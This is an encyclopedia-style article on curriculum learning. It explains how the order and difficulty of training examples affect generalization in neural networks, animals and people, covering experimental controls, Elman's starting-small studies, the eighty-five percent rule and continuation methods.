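# Curriculum learning: how the order and difficulty of training examples affect generalization

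## What a curriculum is and how to tell whether it helped

Curriculum learning is a method of training machine-learning systems in which the selection of training examples changes during training, usually from easy to hard. Ordinary training draws examples at random from the whole collection throughout. Researchers hope that a system that has mastered easy examples will learn hard ones sooner or end up handling new ones better. Some experiments show these benefits, but many others show no gain. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers measured and what they compared the curriculum with.

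### How a model trains

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In supervised learning, each training example pairs an input with the correct answer, called a label. For example, the input might be a photograph and the label the word "cat", or the input an arithmetic problem and the label its solution. The loss is a number that measures how far the model's output is from the label, so a confident wrong answer gives a high loss. Language models train in much the same way, with the next word of a text as the label.

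Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the computer takes a small batch of examples, calculates how the loss on that batch would change if each parameter moved slightly (the gradient), and shifts every parameter in the direction that reduces the loss. The update is θ ← θ − η∇L, where θ stands for the parameters, ∇L is the gradient, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. A curriculum keeps this rule and changes only which examples can enter the batch.

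Reinforcement learning works without labels. The learner acts, for example by making a move in a game or writing out a solution, and receives a reward if the result is good. Training then makes the rewarded actions more likely. Easy tasks are useful at the start because a learner that starts on a hard task may never earn a reward and so may learn nothing.

The goal of training is generalization, which means performing well on examples the model did not train on. Low training loss is not enough to show this, because a large network can memorize its training examples. Researchers therefore measure generalization on a held-out test set, which may resemble the training data or be harder than anything in it.

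### Scoring and pacing

Hacohen and Weinshall (2019), in *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks*, split a curriculum into two parts that most later work has kept. A scoring function assigns each of the N training examples a difficulty, which is used to sort them from easiest to hardest. A pacing function g(t) sets the size of the pool at step t, and each batch is drawn at random from the g(t) easiest examples. *A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (2020) calls these parts a difficulty measurer and a training scheduler. One of Hacohen and Weinshall's pacing functions is a staircase, g(t) = N · min(s · c^⌊t/k⌋, 1), where s is the starting fraction and the pool grows by a factor of c every k steps. With s = 0.1, c = 2 and k = 1,000, the model trains on the easiest 10 percent of the data for the first 1,000 steps, then on the easiest 20, 40 and 80 percent for 1,000 steps each,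 and on all of it from step 4,000. Sorting from hardest to easiest instead gives an anti-curriculum.

Some schedules drop easy examples later in training, or use all the data throughout and change only the weights on the examples' losses, so they can't be described as a growing pool. *Disentangling Curriculum Learning in NLP* (Toborek, Seiffarth and colleagues, 2026) covers these cases by defining a schedule as each example's expected contribution to the parameter update at each stage. That contribution is proportional to the chance of drawing the example times the weight of its loss.

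The harder choice is the score. Most datasets come with no ranking from easy to hard, which, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, may have kept curricula from wider use. Four kinds of score are common:

- Human judgement: experts rate the examples, or the school grade of a question stands in for a rating.
- Length: short sentences, or problems with few reasoning steps, count as easy.
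- A reference model's loss: a separate model trains on the data first, and the examples it fits badly count as hard.
- The learner's own success rate: the share of its attempts at a problem that succeed, which rises as it improves.

These scores often disagree. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated the difficulty of questions in six benchmarks from the recorded answers of more than 4,000 language models on each. They used a statistical model from educational testing in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. Human-based measures mostly correlated weakly with these estimates. The highest rank correlation was 0.56, for answer length on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. For the number of reasoning steps, the correlation was 0.49 on GSM8K,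 a set of school word problems, but −0.08 on MATH. A curriculum that sorts MATH by reasoning steps is therefore close to random in its order of difficulty for language models.

Model-based difficulty scores agree better with one another, at least for images. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) compared six such scores across two network designs and found high rank correlations among them. But in mathematical reasoning, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried five measures of difficulty in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* and found that neither easy-first nor hard-first ordering was consistently better. A reader therefore learns rather little from the label "curriculum". In some of the 107 language-processing strategies that Toborek and colleagues surveyed, even mislabelled or off-topic examples count as "hard", so these curricula partly filter out bad data.

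### Speed, final accuracy and harder cases

"The curriculum helped" can mean that training went faster, that the finished model was more accurate on data like its training data, or that it did better on harder cases. One of these can happen without the others.

*Curriculum Learning with Adam* (Weber, Jumelet and colleagues, 2023) gives a clear example of a curriculum that sped up learning but barely changed the final result. The study took RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, and trained it further to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. In one setting, a curriculum that used loss as its score reached 84.2 percent accuracy after 750 steps, against 77.8 percent without a curriculum. By the end of training, the figures were 88.4 and 88.2. An experimenter would therefore have reported a gain of six points at step 750 but almost no gain at the end. Both reports would be correct,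 since a team that can run only 750 steps does get a better model with the curriculum. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2026), on language-model pretraining, reports the effects on speed and performance separately. Curricula needed 18 to 45 percent fewer steps to match the baseline's performance, and they improved results by up to 3.5 percent when ordinary random sampling followed them.

Average accuracy can also hide a change in which cases the model gets right, and whether that change is an improvement depends on what the model is for. In *Curriculum Learning as Transport*, Shin and Alvarez-Melis (2026) built 12 synthetic tasks with 33 ways of grading their difficulty, and compared a smooth easy-to-hard schedule with random sampling. With the smallest training budget, both methods averaged 56.6 percent. The curriculum scored 46.3 percent on the hardest level, compared with 39.9 percent for random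 sampling, so it must have scored lower than random sampling on easier levels.

The training data in that experiment included even the hardest level, so a stricter test would use problems harder than any in the training data. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) trained language models on arithmetic word problems that took 1 to 5 inference steps, then tested them on problems that took 6 to 18. Easy-to-hard order gave no consistent advantage over random order on these longer problems or on the easier test problems. They compared only final accuracy, so learning speed may still have differed. Their curricula included the harder training levels by the end, unlike training that uses only easy problems and relies on the skill carrying over to harder ones.

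### A worked example

Suppose a training set has 500 easy examples and 500 hard ones, and training is limited to 10,000 random draws of one example each. Under the curriculum, the first 5,000 draws come from the easy examples and the last 5,000 from the whole set.

In the first phase, each easy example comes up 5,000 / 500 = 10 times on average. In the second phase, every example comes up 5,000 / 1,000 = 5 times on average. Over the run, an easy example is therefore used about 15 times and a hard one about 5 times, whereas random sampling would have used each about 10 times. Because the draws are random, about three of the 500 hard examples will never come up.

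So the curriculum has changed two things at once. It has moved easy examples to the front, and it has also tripled their exposure (the number of times an example is used over all of training) relative to hard ones. If the curriculum beats random sampling, either change could be the reason. Other schedules with the same budget help to pull the two apart:

| Schedule | First 5,000 draws | Last 5,000 draws | Average uses, easy | Average uses, hard |
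|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curriculum | easy half | all | 15 | 5 |
| Random order | all | all | 10 | 10 |
| Hard first | hard half | all | 5 | 15 |
| Randomly ordered growing set | a random half | all | 10 | 10 |
| Fixed mixture | 3 easy to 1 hard | 3 easy to 1 hard | 15 | 5 |
| Curriculum run backwards | all | easy half | 15 | 5 |

### The controls a fair test needs

Any test of a curriculum needs random order as a baseline, because practitioners would otherwise use it. Beating this baseline shows that the schedule as a whole helped, but not which part of it was responsible.

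Training on hard examples first tests whether the direction of the order matters. If it works as well as easy-first training, that is evidence against the theory that learners need easy material early. In *Ladders of Thought* (2026), a study of models trained on reasoning problems, staged easy-to-hard training beat random order and hard-to-easy training came last, as the theory predicts. But this control is not enough, because reversing the order also changes how much practice learners get at each difficulty. As the table shows, hard-first learners get three times as much practice on hard examples as on easy ones. A result in either direction may therefore reflect the amount of practice rather than the order.

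The randomly ordered growing set uses the same pacing as the curriculum but ignores difficulty scores. Half of the examples, chosen at random, are available from the start, and the rest join later. Each example is still used either 15 or 5 times, but easy and hard examples both average 10 uses. If this schedule performs as well as the curriculum, the difficulty score contributed nothing, and any gain came from repeating a small set early on. Hacohen and Weinshall used this control, as did Wu and colleagues. *Confusion-Aware Transfer Teacher Curriculum Learning Framework* also uses it, for image classification. In that paper, neither easy-first nor hard-first order improved on standard training with the full dataset, but with a fifth of the data, easy-first order beat random order by up to 8.7 percentage points.

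To isolate the effect of timing, a curriculum has to be compared with runs that use each example as often as it does. The fixed mixture in the table does this by drawing three easy examples for every hard one throughout, with no progression. The backwards run has the same totals in the opposite order. Shin and Alvarez-Melis made both kinds of comparison. The fixed mixture stayed stronger on easy levels but lacked the curriculum's gains on hard ones, and the forward order beat the backward order on the hardest level in 92 of 99 comparisons. This is good evidence that timing can matter by itself. It doesn't show whether the benefit comes from starting easy or from finishing hard, since networks tend to do best on what they were trained on last. The effects were also much weaker in Shin and Alvarez-Melis's experiments with pretrained models and real data, where difficulty labels are noisier.

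When training passes through the data only once, as it often does in language-model pretraining, every ordering gives each example the same exposure. Other properties of the data can still vary with difficulty. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) sorted text from many sources by linguistic scores, which also changed when each source appeared. An effect of seeing one kind of text late could then be mistaken for an effect of difficulty.

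Mordig and colleagues equalized compute in the usual way, by giving every schedule the same number of gradient updates at the same batch size. But equal updates can take unequal compute when harder examples are longer. Suppose that in the worked example an easy item is 100 words long and a hard one 300. Random order then processes 2 million words in its 10,000 draws. The curriculum makes 7,500 easy draws and 2,500 hard ones, so it processes 1.5 million words, a quarter less. Matching the schedules by draws therefore puts the curriculum at a disadvantage, because matching them by words processed would allow it more draws. The compute used for scoring should also be counted, since a reference model may take as long to train as the final one.

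The control that experimenters most easily miss is tuning each schedule equally well. A curriculum can act as a hidden change to training settings such as the learning rate. Hacohen and Weinshall point out that a small early pool acts like a higher learning rate, so the learning rate must be tuned separately for each schedule. They add that an earlier curriculum study led by Weinshall skipped this step, which may have tainted its results.

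Weber and colleagues traced one way this happens. Adam, a widely used version of gradient descent, sets the size of each step by dividing a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. The second average has a longer memory, so when a curriculum makes gradients grow over time, the first average rises before the second catches up, and the steps lengthen. Raising the learning rate has the same effect. The curriculum's six-point lead at step 750 came from runs whose learning rate was too low. At the best learning rate, training without a curriculum was ahead at that step, 87.6 percent to 79.5, though the curriculum runs varied widely. Both finished at about 90 percent. When Weber and colleagues gave the two averages equal memory, the curriculum's early advantage disappeared.

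A curriculum also adds settings to tune, and trying more settings makes a good result by chance more likely. Wu and colleagues tried 180 pacing functions for each of three orders. Even if the choice of pacing function made no difference, the best of 180 would score about 2.7 standard deviations above the average by chance. They therefore ran ordinary training the same number of times, 540 in all, and used its best result as the baseline. Many curricula beat the average ordinary run, but on clean data with a normal training time, none was significantly better than this baseline.

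Tuning also covers how the learning rate changes during a run, since most training lowers it towards the end. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) compares ways of adding a fixed amount of mathematical text to a language model's training on web pages. When the learning rate fell throughout this stage, mixing the mathematics in early gave a lower final loss on mathematical text than saving it all for the end. With a constant learning rate, saving it for the end gave the lower loss. Late in a decaying schedule the steps are tiny, so examples seen then barely change the model. An easy-to-hard curriculum puts its hard examples at the end, so it can lose to random order because of the learning rate rather than the difficulty of the examples.

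## Shaping, scaffolding and starting small: animals, children and early networks to 1999

Animal trainers and teachers started with easy tasks and moved to harder ones long before anyone trained a neural network that way. Psychologists tested the practice on animals and people, and in the 1990s cognitive scientists tried it on small networks to study how children learn language. Their experiments raised the same problems of comparison that later curriculum research faced.

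### Shaping and easy-to-hard training in animals

In *How to Teach Animals* (1951), the psychologist B. F. Skinner described training techniques that he said were faster and more reliable than those of professional animal trainers. One was shaping, in which the trainer rewards rough approximations of the target behaviour and gradually demands closer ones. The Swiss university EPFL quotes Skinner's account of drawing a pigeon to a spot in its cage. The trainer first gives the bird food whenever it turns slightly towards the spot. Once it turns that way often, the trainer withholds food until it also moves a little towards the spot, and so on. Each stage makes the next behaviour common enough to reward. Without these stages, the bird would face a sparse reward, one given only for full success.

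Shaping changes what earns a reward, but in 1952 the psychologist Douglas Lawrence changed the training examples instead. He trained rats to tell two levels of brightness apart, which is harder the closer the levels are. Rats that began with an easy pair later did better on a hard pair than rats that had practised the hard pair all along. Psychologists call this transfer along a continuum, or the easy-to-hard effect, and have also found it in dogs, pigeons and octopuses.

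The result is surprising because the rats that did better had spent less of their training on the hard pair. Lawrence's explanation was that the easy pair teaches the animal to attend to brightness, which still matters when the pair becomes hard. Other psychologists thought that the animal's responses to the easy pair spread to similar stimuli. On either account, easy practice helps because the hard problem has the same solution. But the comparison can't show that the easy trials had to come first. The other rats saw no easy pairs, so easy trials might have helped just as much if Lawrence had mixed them in throughout.

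### Help that fades and tasks that get harder

Teachers can also make a hard task manageable by helping the learner. In the 1930s, the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky used the term "zone of proximal development" for the range between what a child can do alone and what they can do with help, and he argued that teaching should aim at this range. In 1976, the psychologists David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross called such help scaffolding. In their study, a tutor helped children aged three to five build a pyramid from interlocking wooden blocks, leaving as much as possible to the child and stepping in when the child got stuck. The study described how tutoring works but did not compare it with other ways of teaching, so it offers little evidence on how much scaffolding improves learning.

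In scaffolding, the child works on the whole pyramid from the start and gets less help over time, whereas Lawrence's rats got no help and their task became harder. Machine-learning curricula include both approaches. An engineer can give a language model all but the last step of a worked solution, ask it to finish, and then provide less and less of the solution, or can start with one-step problems and move on to ten-step ones. A model trained with help may come to depend on it, so researchers have to test the model without help.

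### Elman's case for starting small

In *Learning and development in neural networks*, Elman (1993) tried staging a network's tasks and also tried limiting the network itself. The network had to predict the next word in sentences from a small artificial language, such as "boys who chase dogs see girls". To predict "see" rather than "sees", it had to remember through the clause "who chase dogs" that "boys" is plural. Elman used a simple recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and feeds its internal state back in as an extra input at the next word. This feedback is its only memory of earlier words.

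When the network trained on the full language from the start, it failed even on the training sentences. It sometimes matched a subject with a distant verb but got a closer pair wrong, as in "the girl chase". It still failed when Elman tried other starting weights, network designs and learning settings.

He then divided the training into five phases, each with its own set of 10,000 sentences, which the network went through five times. The first set contained only simple sentences, without relative clauses. The share of complex sentences then rose to 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent. This time the network learned the language well enough to handle new sentences. Elman compared its predictions with estimates of how likely each word was to come next, using a similarity measure on which a perfect match scores 1. The network averaged 0.852.

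Elman pointed out that children hear complex sentences from the beginning, but their memory grows. In a second experiment he therefore used the full language throughout but wiped the network's feedback after every third or fourth word. In later phases he wiped it after every four or five words, then five or six, then six or seven, and finally not at all. The first phase needed 12 passes instead of five, but the network ended up as good as the one that had started with simple sentences.

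Elman's explanation is that a short memory filters the data. A network that forgets after a few words can learn only from simple sentences and short fragments. From these it can learn to distinguish nouns from verbs, singular from plural, and verbs that take an object from verbs that don't. Complex sentences obscure these basic patterns by putting clauses within clauses. Gradient descent moves the weights in small steps, so what a network learns first limits what it can easily learn next. Learning the right basic categories first rules out many wrong solutions.

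The same reasoning implies that starting small can do harm, and Elman gave an example. The function "exclusive or" (XOR) takes two inputs and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. If the trainer leaves out the case in which both are 1, the three remaining cases also fit ordinary "or". A network that trains on those three learns "or", and it typically can't adjust when the fourth case is added.

### Rohde and Plaut's contrary results

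Four years later, Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, repeated Elman's experiment with staged sentences and got the opposite result. Their networks had the same basic design as his. Half made 26 passes through a set in which 75 percent of the sentences were complex. The other half made 15 passes through sets with 0, 25 and 50 percent complex sentences, then the remaining 11 through the 75 percent set. Over 240 runs on six versions of the language, starting with the full language gave lower error overall, and starting simple was not better on any version.

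Five of the versions had rules of meaning as well as grammar. For example, only people could walk something, and the thing they walked had to be a dog. The more often these rules linked a relative clause to the noun it described, the larger the advantage of starting with the full language. Rohde and Plaut argue that recurrent networks learn short-range patterns first without being made to. Links of meaning then help the network connect words that are further apart. A network trained first on only simple sentences may form representations that it has to rebuild when complex ones are added.

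Elman's network most likely failed on the full language because of its training settings, so he had probably compared his curriculum with a badly tuned baseline. He used a learning rate of 0.1 and starting weights within 0.001 of zero. Rohde and Plaut searched a wide range of settings and chose a learning rate of 0.004, starting weights within 1 of zero, and a different measure of error. With settings like Elman's, their networks trained on the full language had a squared error of 0.088, about 20 times the 0.0042 they reached with the new settings.

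That doesn't explain why staged training made Elman's network succeed. Even with settings like his, Rohde and Plaut's networks did worse when they started simple, with an error of 0.107. The two studies also scored predictions differently. Elman estimated word probabilities from sample sentences, whereas Rohde and Plaut calculated the exact probabilities from the grammar. They found that estimates from even 250,000 sentences were poor, so Elman's scores are hard to compare with theirs.

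Rohde and Plaut did find one extreme case in which starting simple helped. In this version, every sentence in the final set was complex, and nothing in a relative clause depended on the main clause, not even whether a verb was singular or plural. The network therefore had to carry information about the main clause across relative clauses that gave no clue to it. Starting simple cut the error from 0.105 to 0.064. Rohde and Plaut think such gaps are not typical of natural language, where the words in between usually relate to the words on either side.

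Elman's other method did not help either. Rohde and Plaut (1999), in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, concluded that networks needed neither simplified sentences nor a limited memory, and that both became a hindrance as the languages grew more like English. This is strong evidence against Elman's claim that such networks must start small to learn a language like his, but weaker evidence about children, who differ from a network with 70 hidden units in many ways.

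### The eighty-five percent rule

*The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning* (Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues, 2019) derived how hard tasks should be for a learner that benefits from having them matched to its ability. The derivation covers tasks with two possible responses, such as judging whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right.

Let Δ be the ease of an item, meaning how far it lies from the boundary between the two answers. The learner perceives h = Δ + n, where n is random noise with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. It answers correctly when h is above zero. Skill is β = 1/σ, so a skilled learner has little noise. The error rate is then

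ER = Φ(−βΔ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Errors become rarer as items get easier or as skill grows.

The learner improves by gradient descent on its error rate. An item therefore teaches it most when a small gain in skill would reduce the error rate most. That reduction is

−∂ER/∂β = Δ · φ(βΔ),

where φ is the height of the bell curve. If x = βΔ, this equals x · φ(x) / β. Skill is fixed at any given moment, so the teacher only has to choose the x that makes x · φ(x) largest. The derivative is φ(x) · (1 − x²), which is zero at x = 1. The best item therefore has βΔ = 1, and the learner gets it wrong with probability Φ(−1), or 15.87 percent of the time.

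Learners gain little from very easy items because they already get nearly all of them right. They also gain little from very hard ones, because their answers are close to a coin flip and a bit more skill barely changes the odds. The peak in learning speed between these extremes is broad. According to the formula, learning runs at about 80 percent of its top speed at an error rate of 7 percent and at 73 percent at an error rate of 31 percent. It falls below half the maximum at error rates of 2 or 40 percent. A teacher who aims for 85 percent accuracy and gets 75 or 90 therefore loses little.

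The rule also produces a curriculum, because the best ease is Δ = 1/β and a learner whose skill has doubled therefore needs items half as far from the boundary. If the teacher holds the error rate constant in this way, skill grows with the square root of training time. With fixed difficulty, the items become too easy and skill grows far more slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of time.

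The figure of 85 percent depends on several assumptions:

- There are two possible answers, and the learner sees one item at a time. With large batches and fast learning, Wilson and colleagues suggest that mixing in harder items may be better.
- The noise is normally distributed. Two distributions in which large errors are more common, the Laplace and the Cauchy, give 82 and 75 percent.
- Learning reduces the amount of noise but doesn't change the shape of its distribution.
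- The learner uses gradient descent. An ideal Bayesian learner with perfect memory would draw the same conclusions from the same examples in any order.

The rule also maximizes the immediate rate of learning, which may not be best over a whole course of training. Wilson and colleagues tested it only in simulations, not on people. In one, a two-layer network learned to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, or as small or large, while the program held its training error rate at a chosen level between 5 and 30 percent. After 5,000 trials, accuracy on new digits was highest at or near the predicted level, about 10 percentage points above the worst setting. Wilson and colleagues note that psychologists commonly adjust tasks to give 80 to 85 percent accuracy. Designers of curricula for artificial agents also favour tasks of intermediate difficulty, but often aim for a success rate nearer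 50 percent.

### Experiments with people

Studies of human learners have given mixed support to starting small. In *When Less is Less and When Less is More*, Conway, Ellefson and Christiansen (2003) showed students strings of letters in which some letters stood for nouns and others for verbs. Simple strings had one noun–verb pair, and longer ones had further pairs inserted in the middle. One group saw the strings in order of complexity and another saw them in random order. Both groups saw each string three times. The students then judged whether new strings followed the rules, a test where guessing would score 50 percent. The staged group got 63.0 percent right and the random group 52.8 percent. When new pairs were added at the end of a string instead of in the middle, the scores were 70.0 and 54.9 percent.

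The advantage disappeared when Conway and colleagues replaced the letters with spoken syllables. The staged and random groups scored 52.8 and 52.2 percent on the first type of string, and 60.0 and 57.5 percent on the second. Each group had only seven to nine students, so the experiments could easily have missed a modest benefit or exaggerated a large one.

A much larger experiment supports easy-to-hard order for a visual task. In *Curriculum Learning in Humans and Neural Networks*, Strittmatter, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2026) tested 200 people on clouds of dots that were mostly yellow or mostly blue and drifted up or down. Under an XOR rule, one key was correct for "yellow and up" and "blue and down", and another was correct for the other two combinations. For one group, the share of dots moving together fell gradually from 100 to 40 percent over 100 training trials, which made the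 direction harder to see. A second group had the same levels in random order, and a third had 40 percent throughout. Everyone then took the same 16 hard test trials.

Of the people who trained from easy to hard, 60 percent scored above 65 percent accuracy on the test, compared with 40 percent of those who trained in random order and 30 percent of those who trained only on hard trials. The random-order group is a control that Lawrence's design lacked, because it had the same easy trials at different times. Since the hard-only group also ended on hard trials, ending on them can't be the whole reason for the benefit. Strittmatter and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on sounds in which increasing difficulty also worked better than decreasing difficulty.

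A fourth group saw the same levels of movement as the easy-to-hard group, but its early trials mostly covered one half of the rule. Someone might see mainly yellow dots at first, where direction alone gives the answer, and later mainly blue dots, where the keys for the two directions are swapped. Only 16 percent of this group scored above 65 percent on the test. Like Elman's network with the missing XOR case, people in this group could do well early on with a rule that was wrong for the whole task.

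Yet grouping related examples can also help people. In *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization* (Dekker, Otto and Summerfield, 2022), participants learned where on a screen each of 25 coloured shapes belonged. For example, colour might determine the horizontal position and shape the vertical one. Participants trained on nine of the shapes and had to place the other 16 by combining what they had learned about each feature. When training covered one feature and then the other, 47 of 58 people succeeded, compared with 36 of 60 when the same kinds of examples came in mixed order. None of the examples was meant to be easier than the others, so the curriculum did not order them by difficulty.

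In the placement task, a person who has learned what colour means can keep that knowledge and add shape to it, but in the XOR task, what a person learns about direction from yellow dots is wrong for blue ones. This difference also fits Elman's argument that early examples help when they teach a component of the full solution.

Grouping examples did not help standard neural networks in the placement task, and almost none solved the version just described with either order. Dekker and colleagues then added a mechanism that opens connections between inputs and outputs that change together, after which the networks, like people, scored higher on average with grouped examples. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* offers another explanation, in which people infer a rule from the examples they have just seen, without the slow changes in connection strength used in ordinary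 network training.

Strittmatter and colleagues also ran their four schedules on networks with only four hidden units. After the initial training, 11.5 percent of the easy-to-hard networks scored above 65 percent on hard examples, compared with 1.1 percent after random order and none after the other two schedules. The random-order and hard-only networks caught up after about a thousand times as much further training on hard examples, but those that had started with half of the rule never did. Easy-to-hard order therefore sped up learning in these networks but gave no lasting advantage over random order. It is unknown whether people would also catch up, because the human experiment lasted about five minutes.

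## The 2009 definition of curriculum learning and the continuation-method explanation

Elman's results conflicted with Rohde and Plaut's, leaving it unclear whether learning machines gain anything from starting small. In *Curriculum Learning*, Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) took up this question for machine learning in general. They formally defined a curriculum, reported gains on several small problems, and suggested that a curriculum works like a continuation method, which first solves a smoothed version of an optimization problem and then gradually removes the smoothing.

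### A sequence of reweighted distributions

Let P(z) be the probability of drawing example z in ordinary training. A curriculum gives each example a weight W_λ(z) between 0 and 1, where λ runs from 0 at the start of the curriculum to 1 at the end. At stage λ, the learner draws its examples from the distribution

Q_λ(z) ∝ W_λ(z) · P(z),

where ∝ means that the products are scaled to add up to 1. The sequence counts as a curriculum if it meets three conditions:

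- Every weight reaches 1 at the end, so that Q₁ = P and the learner finishes on the target distribution.
- No weight ever falls. An example that has entered the training set stays in it.
- The entropy of Q_λ keeps rising. Entropy, −Σ Q log Q, measures how evenly a distribution is spread, so the examples have to become more varied.

If four examples are equally likely in ordinary training, weights of 1, 1, 0 and 0 give them probabilities of 50, 50, 0 and 0 percent, with an entropy of 1 bit. Raising the third weight to ½ changes the probabilities to 40, 40, 20 and 0 percent and increases the entropy to 1.52 bits. When all the weights are 1, each probability is 25 percent and the entropy is 2 bits. The first example's share of training falls from 50 to 25 percent, although its weight stays at 1, because the third and fourth weights rise.

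The entropy condition matters when the target distribution is lopsided. Suppose one hard example makes up 90 percent of it and two easy ones make up 5 percent each. Starting with the easy pair gives 1 bit of entropy, and adding the hard example lowers it to 0.57 bits, so this easy-to-hard schedule is not a curriculum under the definition.

None of the three conditions involves difficulty, and Bengio and colleagues leave the designer to decide what "easy" means. A schedule that starts with the hard half of the data and then adds the easy half can meet all three conditions, and so can the randomly ordered growing set that later researchers used as a control. The definition also excludes some schedules that most researchers would call curricula. For example, the schedules of Shin and Alvarez-Melis end with mostly hard examples, so the weights on easy ones fall, which the definition does not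 allow.

### Toy classifiers, shapes and a growing vocabulary

The first experiment tested whether easy examples are useful at all. Bengio and colleagues generated points from two overlapping classes and trained a linear support vector machine, which separates classes with a straight line, on 50 of them. Because the classes overlap, even the ideal line gets 15.9 percent of points wrong. The trained classifier got 17.1 percent wrong on average, or 16.3 percent when trained only on points on the correct side of the ideal line. Removing the confusing points eliminated about two-thirds of the avoidable error. This was not yet a curriculum, because the training set did not change over time, and choosing the points required knowing the ideal line.

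The next experiment used a perceptron, a single-layer network, with some inputs that were irrelevant to the label. In the easiest examples, all the irrelevant inputs were set to zero. The perceptron was updated once on each of 200 examples. Over 500 repetitions, its final error was significantly lower when the examples came in order of difficulty than when they came in random order. Each example was used once in both cases, so the difference can't be due to seeing some examples more often. But training stopped after 200 updates, so the result may reflect only faster learning. Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2021) later solved a similar model mathematically in *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* and found faster learning but little effect on final performance.

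The third experiment trained a network with three hidden layers to classify shapes in 32 by 32 pixel images as rectangles, ellipses or triangles. The easy training set contained only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. Training began on this set and switched completely to the full range of shapes after a chosen number of passes, from 2 to 128. It stopped after 256 passes in total, or earlier if the error on a validation set stopped improving. Switching after 128 passes gave the lowest test error over 20 random starts for each setting. The learning rate and network size were chosen to suit training without a curriculum, which if anything favoured the baseline.

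A network trained with the curriculum had also seen extra images. To check whether this explained the gain, Bengio and colleagues trained a network on both sets mixed together. It did significantly worse than the best curriculum, and about as well as a curriculum that switched after 16 passes. This comparison is close to the fixed-mixture control, but because of early stopping, the two networks may not have seen each image the same number of times. Bengio and colleagues did not test the opposite order. *An Empirical Comparison of Syllabuses for Curriculum Learning* (2018) points out that the abrupt switch also makes the experiment hard to distinguish from transfer learning, in which a network trains on one task and then moves to a related one.

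The largest experiment trained a language model on 631 million five-word stretches of Wikipedia. The model learned to score the true last word higher than a randomly chosen replacement. In the first pass, the curriculum model trained only on the 270 million stretches made up entirely of the 5,000 most common words. Each later pass added 5,000 words, up to 20,000. The baseline model used all 20,000 from the start. The curriculum model overtook it after about a billion updates, shortly after reaching the full vocabulary. At the end, the average logarithm of the true word's rank among the 20,000 was 2.78 with the curriculum and 2.83 without. If these are natural logarithms, the typical rank improved from about 17 to about 16.

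That gain is statistically significant but small, and the experiment can't establish that order caused it. By the time the full vocabulary came in, the curriculum model had trained three times on the stretches of text containing only very common words and had seen none containing the rarest words. A baseline with the same extra practice on common words might have done as well.

### How a continuation method works

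Gradient descent moves only downhill, so it can get stuck in a local minimum, a point lower than everything nearby but not the lowest overall. A function with only one valley, such as a convex (bowl-shaped) one, has no such traps. A continuation method starts from a function like that and changes it step by step into the real one:

1. Choose a family of functions g(x; σ) that equals the real objective f(x) when σ = 0 and gets smoother as σ grows.
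2. Set σ high enough that g is easy to minimize, and find its minimum.
3. Lower σ slightly and run gradient descent on the new function, starting from the previous minimum.
4. Repeat until σ reaches 0.

The usual way to smooth f is to replace its value at each point with a weighted average of the values around that point, using bell-shaped (Gaussian) weights of width σ. Chemists have used continuation to find low-energy arrangements of molecules, and computer-vision researchers have used it since the 1980s.

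The function f(x) = x² − cos 5x illustrates the method. Its graph is a bowl with ripples, and its lowest point is at x = 0, where f = −1. It has local minima at x = ±1.16, where f = 0.46, and at x = ±2.28, where f = 4.80. Gradient descent with small steps from x = 1 converges to the local minimum at x = 1.16.

Averaging turns x² into x² + σ², which has the same shape. It turns cos 5x into exp(−12.5σ²) · cos 5x, because peaks and troughs partly cancel. The smoothed function is therefore

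g(x; σ) = x² + σ² − exp(−12.5σ²) · cos 5x.

Its second derivative is 2 + 25 · exp(−12.5σ²) · cos 5x. The function is convex if this is never negative. That requires exp(−12.5σ²) to be at most 2/25, which means σ must be at least about 0.45. The table shows how the minima change as σ shrinks.

| σ | exp(−12.5σ²) | Local minima of the smoothed function |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0 (convex) |
| 0.4 | 0.14 | 0 |
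| 0.3 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 0, ±1.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0, ±1.15, ±2.21 |
| 0 | 1 | 0, ±1.16, ±2.28 |

Gradient descent at σ = 0.5 ends at 0 from any starting point. The first pair of side valleys appears only when σ falls to about 0.28, and the next pair at about 0.10. By then the search is already at the lowest point, and it stays there.

This works because the lowest point lies at the bottom of the broad bowl. If we change the function to x² − 6 · exp(−50(x − 2)²), the bottom of the bowl is still at x = 0, where the function is about 0, but a narrow hole near x = 2 reaches down to about −2. Smoothing with σ = 1 makes the hole ten times as wide and a tenth as deep. The smoothed function is convex, with its minimum at about x = 0.09. As σ shrinks, that minimum moves back to 0, and the search ends there without finding the hole.

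### What Mobahi and Fisher proved

Mobahi and Fisher (2015), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Optimization by Gaussian Continuation*, derived a limit on how bad the result can be. If the method ends at the point x̂, then

f(x̂) ≤ w₁ · f† + w₂ · √α,

where f† is the minimum of the smoothed function at the start and w₁ and w₂ are positive numbers that don't depend on f. The quantity α, which they call optimization complexity, measures how rough f is by giving extra weight to its rapid variations. For some functions, including sums of bell-shaped bumps, α has an exact formula, so one can calculate the limit without running the search. The proof assumes that an unbroken path leads from the first minimum to the last point. It doesn't show that this point is the global minimum, and the example with the narrow hole rules out any such guarantee for functions in general.

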